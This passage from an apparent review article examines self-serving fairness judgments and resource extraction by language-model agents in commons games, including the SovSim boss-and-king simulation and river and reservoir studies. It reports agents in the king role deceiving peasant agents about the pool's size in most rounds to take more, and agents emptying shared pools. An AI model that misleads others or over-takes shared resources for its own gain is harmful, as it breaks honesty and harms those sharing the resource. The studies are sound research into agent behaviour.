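| Made the safer choice | 47% | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Made the riskier choice | 66% | 62% | 66% | 57% |

People who had chosen the safer place claimed nearly half of the credit but accepted less than a third of the blame. Among agents, those who had taken the bigger risk shifted the blame most. An average could make the agents' bias look like a milder version of people's, when it arises in a different situation.

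People who gave more weight to their partner's preferences also tended to show less bias, with a correlation of −0.25. Among agents the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, after Okada and colleagues controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's statements about responsibility therefore did little to predict its willingness to compromise. If the same is true of fairness, asking agents what share they consider fair may not help to predict how much they harvest.

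The payoffs were equal regardless of the ratings, so the ratings were not claims to a larger share. They would matter in a dispute where rewards depend on contributions, as they could for the couples who overestimated their shares of the housework.

### Whether models only act out a role

A model told that it is a pirate or a fleet owner may produce the statements expected of such a character. Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that assigning a model a social position in a prompt does not put it in that position. A model told that it is a poor woman is not at risk of eviction, and an ordinary chatbot loses nothing when a decision goes against it.

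Neuman distinguishes simulated self-interest, in which a model writes as if it had something to protect, from instrumental self-interest, in which protecting itself helps an agent reach an assigned goal. Agents with lasting memory, tools and long-term objectives could have the instrumental kind. Instructions to maximise a fleet's income also give an agent a reason to take more fish, even if the fleet exists only in its prompt, but that reason does not bias its idea of a fair catch.

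Telling a model which system it is can create a preference. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, had models match positive and negative words with the names of AI systems. When GPT-4o was not told which model it was, it showed no clear preference between GPT and Gemini. After a one-line instruction that it was ChatGPT, 94% of its matches favoured GPT, compared with 0.2% when it was told that it was Gemini.

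Lehr and colleagues argue that this was not role-playing, because Gemini 2.0 Flash remained just as biased when they also told it to be neutral. If the model had only been producing what the prompt seemed to call for, they reason, the instruction should have removed the bias. But role-playing could also explain why the preference reversed when the prompt gave the model another name, and the neutrality instruction may have been too weak to override the role. The word test also measures favourable associations, which are quite different from judgments about who deserves what.

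Results from the treasure task make the simplest version of the role-playing explanation, that models merely perform the character in the prompt, less likely. Han and colleagues told models that they were either generous or selfish people. If the models were only playing these characters, they should have judged fewer shares fair when told they were selfish, but neither description consistently raised or lowered the rate at which they judged shares fair. The descriptions did change some models' judgements of some kinds of share, though not always in the expected direction.

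An agent that takes too many fish does the same damage to the stock whether its self-interest is real or performed. The distinction matters more for predicting the agent's behaviour, since a performed bias might disappear with a small change to the prompt.

Neuman proposes comparing a model's judgments when it has no assigned identity, when it knows its identity, and when it will be given one later but doesn't yet know which. In a fishery, researchers could ask the same model for a fair division when it represents no fleet, when it represents each of the four fleets in turn, and when it will later be assigned one of them at random. Neuman also suggests using invented group names, which would make it harder for a model to repeat the familiar arguments of real groups.

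### What the judgments imply for a shared resource

None of these tasks has a renewable resource, so nobody had to leave anything for later. A model could judge shares impartially and still exhaust a fishery by overestimating the total catch it can sustain. Many of the agents that shared a lake as equals seem to have exhausted it this way.

The strictest models in the treasure task would probably agree on equal shares if they had equal roles. For unequal roles, the evidence is mixed. The results on blame suggest that agents would favour themselves, especially in disputes with other agents. The divisions of goods suggest that this bias would vary by model and position, so one group's claims might add up to more than there is to share and another's to less.

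Even a bias smaller than people's could deplete a shared resource. The agents' credit-and-blame gap was 38% of the human one. In 1996, unequal groups of people claimed 123% of the total before discussion, an excess of 23%. If the agents' excess were also 38% of the human one, an assumption made only for illustration, unequal agents would claim about 109%. If agents in the simulated lake always took 109% of the sustainable amount, only about a third of the fish would remain after twelve months.

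Choosing a catch is also more like deciding whether to swap treasure than judging whether a share is acceptable. An agent might therefore call 625 tons fair and then take 900, much as the people dividing chocolate chips took more than they claimed.

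## Language-model agents with unequal positions, 2025 to 2026

No published study appears to have recorded both what unequal language-model agents call a fair share and how much they harvest. Researchers would need both to find out whether the agents take what they call fair. The closest simulations record what unequal agents take and, in some cases, the reasons they give. One of them, SovSim, copies an experiment in which people with different amounts of power shared a pool of money.

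### Bosses and kings among people

Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011), in *Bosses and Kings*, put students in anonymous groups of four that played a single round. In 36 of the groups, the members shared a pool of $120. Each person could take up to $30, in steps of $3. Every $3 earned the taker $1, and the four members split whatever remained equally. Someone who takes *z* dollars from a pool that ends up holding *R* dollars therefore earns

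*z*/3 + *R*/4.

Taking $3 from the pool earns a person $1 but shrinks their quarter of it by $0.75, so they gain $0.25. The other three lose $0.75 each, and the group loses $2. If all four take as much as they can, they empty the pool and earn $10 each, compared with $30 each if nobody takes anything.

In nine of the groups, all four members chose at the same time. In eight others, three "workers" chose first, and then a "boss" with the same $30 limit saw their choices and made his own. In the remaining 19, the last player was a "king", who could take everything that three "peasants" had left.

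Groups with a boss earned about as much as groups of equals. Groups with a king earned significantly less, partly because the peasants took more than equals did. The peasants took $16.59 each on average, which left about $70, and the kings then took about $48 of that. Cox and colleagues report the kings' figure as $18.16 because they count only the amount above a baseline of $30.

In a parallel version, each player started with $10 of their own and could contribute to a common fund, which tripled the money. The possible outcomes and payoffs were identical, so a purely selfish king would have taken everything in both versions. The peasants made nearly equivalent choices, yet kings took an average of only $0.63 from the contributions. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, since peasants who contribute their own money leave the king better off, while peasants who take from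 a common pool leave the king worse off. People's sense of what they may take seems to depend on who owned the money first, though Cox and colleagues did not ask participants what was fair.

### The same structure for language-model agents

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes SovSim (Sovereignty over the Commons Simulation), which keeps the $120 pool and the payoff formula but repeats the game for up to twelve rounds. Four agents, usually copies of one model, play without talking to each other. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to $120. If they leave less than $12, the pool collapses. From a full pool, the agents can sustainably take $60 in total, or $15 each.

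Repeating the game changes the incentives. When the others take $15 each, an agent that takes $30 instead of $15 gains $1.25 in that round, but the next round starts with $90 instead of $120. Even a selfish king should hold back, because if the peasants take $15 each, the king can either empty the pool and earn $25 once or take $15 and earn $20 every round.

SovSim has four games: one among equals, one with a boss, one with a king, and one in which the king also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose. The king sees the true size and may announce a false one, and the peasants know this. The table gives the survival rate for each model, based on five runs per game.

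| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
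| Grok-4.1 (fast version) | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 95% | 65% | 27% | 13% |

Six models preserved the pool in every run when the agents were equals and in no run under a king. GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved it every time under a king who could not misreport. The researchers set the models to choose their most likely answer each time, so some models produced identical results in all five runs, which amount to little more than one observation. However, the contrast remained in a test with more random answers. GPT-4o-mini always preserved the pool among equals and always lost it under a king, while GPT-4o preserved it under a king in at least four out of five runs.

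The word "king" does not seem to explain the collapses. When the researchers replaced the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D", GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before.

Poor arithmetic does not explain them well either, although it accounted for many failures among the equal agents in GovSim. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, but its kings ended every run in the first round. One king calculated its first-round payoff for several possible withdrawals and took $72 of the $78 available. It expected the remaining $6 to regrow, but the pool was already below the collapse threshold.

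### Who emptied the pool

Across the eleven models, the pool lasted for less time when the boss or king took a larger fraction of what the others had left (correlation −0.86). The researchers conclude that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the resource.

Part of this correlation is built into the game, because a large enough withdrawal ends the run. The measure also leaves out how much the peasants took before the king moved. The first round under a king is more informative. The table compares six models with the people in the 2011 experiment.

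| Players | Taken by each peasant | Left for the king | Taken by the king | Total taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $16.59 | $70 | $48 | $98 |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84 | $17 | $53 |
| o3 | $19.80 | $61 | $13 | $72 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73 | $26 | $73 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39 | $29 | $110 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75 | $60 | $105 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $76 | $73 | $117 |

With o4-mini, the peasants took a total of $81, which exceeded the $60 limit before counting what the king took. With o3, the peasants took almost the whole sustainable total, and the king pushed the group over it by taking a fairly modest amount. The king clearly caused most of the overuse in that round only with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini.

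*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* concludes that GPT-4o's kings behaved most like human ones, but it compares them with the $18.16 figure. The kings of four of the six models took much less than people did if the comparison uses the full $48. This does not mean the models were more generous, because the people played only once and had no later rounds to save for.

Gemini-3.1-Flash agents reversed the expected pattern. The peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable total in every round, while the king did so in only one round of twelve. The pool survived because the king, the most powerful agent, took little enough to offset the peasants' excess.

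A limit on the last player helped most models. Across the six models in the table, the pool lasted an average of 8.2 rounds under a boss and 4.5 under a king. With the limit, GPT-5 went from failing in every run to succeeding in every run. The limit works whatever the agent believes about fairness, so we can't infer from these results whether a king thought its larger withdrawals were fair.

### What the results reveal about fairness

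The agents in SovSim are unequal in power. A boss moves last but has the same $30 limit as the workers, so the proportional, equal-shares and equal-cuts rules all give each agent $15.

A king could argue for more. If we count each agent's maximum withdrawal as its capacity ($30 for each peasant and $120 for the king), the three rules divide the $60 as follows.

| Rule | Each peasant | King | Total |
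|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $15.00 | $15.00 | $60 |
| Proportional | $8.57 | $34.29 | $60 |
| Equal cuts | $0 | $60.00 | $60 |
| Best rule for each agent | $15.00 | $60.00 | $105 |

The Llama-3.3-70B agents took exactly the amounts in the last row in their first round. This doesn't prove egocentric fairness, because there are other possible explanations. The peasants explained that total withdrawals should stay at or below $60, and the king may have applied the group's limit to itself without subtracting the $45 that the peasants had already taken. Greed could also lead a king to take $60 of the $75 available.

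To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what share the king considered fair. SovSim's main measures cover only how long the pool lasts, how much the agents earn, how equal their earnings are, and how much the boss or king takes. Okada and colleagues, by contrast, asked each agent how much of a joint result was its own doing.

Another measure, per-person overuse, counts how often an agent takes more than an equal share of the sustainable total. It treats equal division as the correct standard, which unequal users may dispute. GPT-5's boss exceeded an equal share in every round, for an overuse score of 100%, yet the pool survived every run. The boss took about $30 and the workers about $9 each, a total of $57. The boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. An observer could reasonably call that unfair, but the pool could sustain the agents' combined withdrawals.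 Four agents who each took $18 would look more equal but would run the pool down.

### The reasons agents gave

Before each choice, the agents wrote a short explanation, and the researchers published a selection. In these, agents that mentioned fairness usually meant equal shares. As one of four equals, a GPT-4o agent divided $60 by four and called $15 "a fair and sustainable per-person extraction". As a worker under a boss, it again called $15 fair and included the same amount for the boss in its $60 total.

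An o3 boss even chose equality when this lowered its immediate payoff. The workers had taken $9 each, and the boss also took $9 "to signal fairness" and encourage them to continue, although taking the maximum of $30 would have earned it another $1.75 in that round. It did not invent a standard that gave bosses more, but this is weak evidence that it valued fairness for its own sake, because it expected restraint to bring larger payoffs later.

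In the published explanations, no king argues that its position entitles it to a larger share. The kings that took most of the pool wrote about maximising their payoff. This is somewhat surprising, because in the game without misreporting, the researchers had told the king that it had "the sovereign right to extract any amount of the remaining pool", which it could have cited as a justification.

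The peasants often expressed distrust when explaining their choices. Several o3 peasants reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took the full $30. That is sensible if the king is going to empty the pool, but in other runs with the same model, the king took only $9 or nothing. The peasants could not talk to the king or obtain a promise.

Some agents meant to conserve the pool and still failed. After the Llama-3.3-70B agents took $105 in the first round, the pool regrew to only $30. The agents could then sustainably take $15 in total, or $3.75 each, but the three peasants settled on $9 each as a balanced amount. Their withdrawals left $3, and the pool collapsed.

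The agents' restraint also depended on whether more rounds remained. Among equals, Llama-3.3-70B, Grok-4.1 and Gemini-3.1-Flash earned exactly $920 per group in every run, which is what four agents earn if they take $15 each for eleven rounds and $30 each in the twelfth, when there is no next round to save for. GPT-4o's king took about $15 in round eleven and about $75 in round twelve, explaining that sustainability no longer mattered. The equal agents were still equal in the last round, so a bias towards oneself cannot explain why they withdrew more. They had been protecting future income, and $15 each was fair only as a way of sharing that restraint.

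Two people also read 360 explanations from six of the models and classified each as concerned with the group or with the agent's own payoff. For GPT-5, 80% of explanations were concerned with the group when it was a boss, 25% when it was a king, and 0% when it was a king who could misreport. These percentages are rough because the researchers sampled only ten explanations for each role in each game. The categories also don't distinguish an agent that knowingly takes too much from one that sincerely believes it deserves more, since both might write mainly about themselves.

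Across six models, kings who could misreport the size of the pool did so in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by understating it. In one run, GPT-4o's king announced $100 instead of $120, the peasants cautiously took $9 each, and the king then took $60. Overall, misreporting gave kings a larger share of the pool but did not measurably reduce how long it lasted. The misreporting looks more like strategy than a sincere belief that their share was fair, since an agent with that belief would have less reason to deceive the others. However, the researchers had asked for an announcement and stated that it did not have to be true, which made deception an obvious option.

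These explanations are only a selection, but they suggest that agents treat an equal split as fair by default, even when the agents are not alike. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) reports a similar habit in negotiations between two agents with different projects. The agents requested identical amounts of a shared resource in 12.5% of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds the joint result was worse than it could have been. The study interprets the equal requests as a way to avoid finding out what the other agent needs. An agent that uses equality as a shortcut may still abandon equality when someone offers a plausible argument for giving that agent more, but neither simulation tested this.

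### Unequal wealth

Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*, had unequal agents contribute to a shared pool rather than take from one, as agents do in SovSim. Three copies of GPT-4o-mini received $20, $50 and $80 and decided how much to give. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each dollar returned about 53 cents to its giver. Each agent knew the others' starting amounts. In comparison groups, all three agents started with the same amount.

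The agent with $80 gave 63% of its money in equal groups but 44% in mixed ones. The differences for the other two agents were small and not statistically significant. Sreedhar and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with people, also, only the richest gave less in mixed groups.

The contributions were much closer to equal percentages than to equal dollar amounts. Equal dollar amounts would have been best for the rich agent, so it does not seem to have adopted a rule that favoured it. The last two columns show how the mixed group would have raised the same $63 under each rule.

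| Starting amount | Percentage given in equal groups | Percentage given in mixed groups | Dollars given in mixed groups | Equal contributions | Proportional contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 39% | 35% | $7 | $20 | $8 |
| $50 | 48% | 42% | $21 | $22 | $21 |
| $80 | 63% | 44% | $35 | $22 | $34 |

The rich agent gave slightly more than its proportional share and the poor agent slightly less. Van Dijk and Wilke found in the 1990s that people with unequal means also tended to contribute in proportion to their means.

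It is still unclear why the rich agent contributed less in mixed groups. It might have adjusted to partners who could give less, or looked for a reason to keep more. It was not simply maximising its payoff, because then it would have given nothing in either kind of group.

The evidence comes from one small model and few groups. The article gives the number of mixed groups as ten in one place and five in another. The agents were told not to talk to each other before the payoffs were announced, so none could argue for a rule. Their contributions fit the proportional rule, but nobody asked the agents whether they thought it was fair.

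### Upstream and downstream farmers

*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia, over 100 years. Upstream farmers have first access to the water, while downstream farmers have first access to the fish in the lake where the river ends. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. The more water upstream farmers use, the less reaches the fields and fish downstream.

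This inequality can support competing ideas of fairness. In one comparison, a simulated national authority gave every household the same number of fields. Downstream households then tended to do better overall because they also had easier access to the fish. An upstream farmer could therefore argue for equal total incomes, while a downstream farmer could argue for equal fields.

The agents could not make either argument because they did not talk. Shi and colleagues measured household budgets and how many households farmed or fished. In the version where language models chose the number of fields directly, the researchers ran each of three models with instructions to be altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested. In all nine combinations of model and instruction, at least one household was in debt after 100 years while another was in profit.

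| Model | Altruistic: poorest and richest household | Balanced: poorest and richest household | Self-interested: poorest and richest household |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 and 1,638 | −2,792 and 1,722 | −7,133 and 2,850 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 and 1,782 | −1,438 and 1,572 | −5,250 and 2,494 |
| QwQ-32B | −970 and 2,193 | −1,504 and 1,954 | −1,215 and 3,250 |

When agents were told to be self-interested, the richest household became richer with every model, which mainly shows that the agents followed instructions. The results for altruistic agents are more informative, because their neighbours still fell into debt even though the agents presumably did not want this. The researchers list expected water, past harvests, costs and the income needed to survive as the information each agent had, but do not mention the neighbours' needs, so an altruistic farmer may have taken too much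 without knowing whom it was harming.

In the human irrigation games described earlier, downstream players who received too little water could stop maintaining the canal, which gave upstream players a reason to take less. Downstream farmers in this simulation had no such control over the water. The researchers found that a tax on irrigation could keep every household solvent, but they tested it with a program that calculated self-interested choices, not with language-model agents. The result therefore doesn't show whether a tax would restrain an agent that thought its water use was fair.

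### Influence in a dispute over a reservoir

In *Who Speaks for the Water?*, Lillo-Saavedra, Salgado-Vargas and colleagues (2026) used a small model, Qwen3-8B, to simulate a dispute between agents over a proposed reservoir in the basin of the Longaví River in Chile. The agents represented 75 smallholders, 25 larger producers with modern irrigation, three elected canal presidents, a forestry company and the state agency in charge of the project. Two of the four scenarios added the local water users' organisation and an environmental group. The agents differed in land, access to water, official role and influence.

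Each month, pairs of agents exchanged arguments, and a separate part of the program assessed whether the listener's view had changed. The researchers recorded support for the reservoir, the kinds of argument used and which agents persuaded which others. They did not simulate how much water anyone took in response.

Arguments about the fair distribution of water were the most common kind in every scenario, at 21% to 24% of the total. Arguments about water security were nearly as common, and those about economic benefits made up about 15%. This is the only one of these simulations in which agents regularly argued about fairness, but the results do not show whether they argued for rules that favoured themselves, because Lillo-Saavedra and colleagues did not break down the fairness arguments by role. The category could include both a smallholder who wants equal access and a large producer who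 wants water in proportion to land.

The researchers had also built some of the concern for fairness into the agents. They based the profiles on interviews and a survey of 293 local water users, and gave the canal-president agents, for example, a mandate centred on equity. An agent with such a profile is following its assigned role when it argues for equity.

Official authority gave the agents little power to persuade. The state agency changed nobody's mind in three scenarios and persuaded others in 10% of its exchanges in the fourth. In the two scenarios without the water users' organisation and the environmental group, smallholders persuading other smallholders accounted for 77% to 79% of all changes of opinion, partly because smallholders made up most of the population and the program often paired them with each other.

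About 41% of the agents supported the reservoir at first, but all the agents opposed it within seven to fourteen months. The forestry company, which held over 3,000 hectares and had far more water than any smallholder, also switched from support to opposition. An agent strongly committed to its own interests should have been less likely to switch, but the researchers suspect that the model's training text may have inclined it to criticise large infrastructure projects. If so, the company's switch reflects the model's general opinions more than a willingness to give up an advantage.
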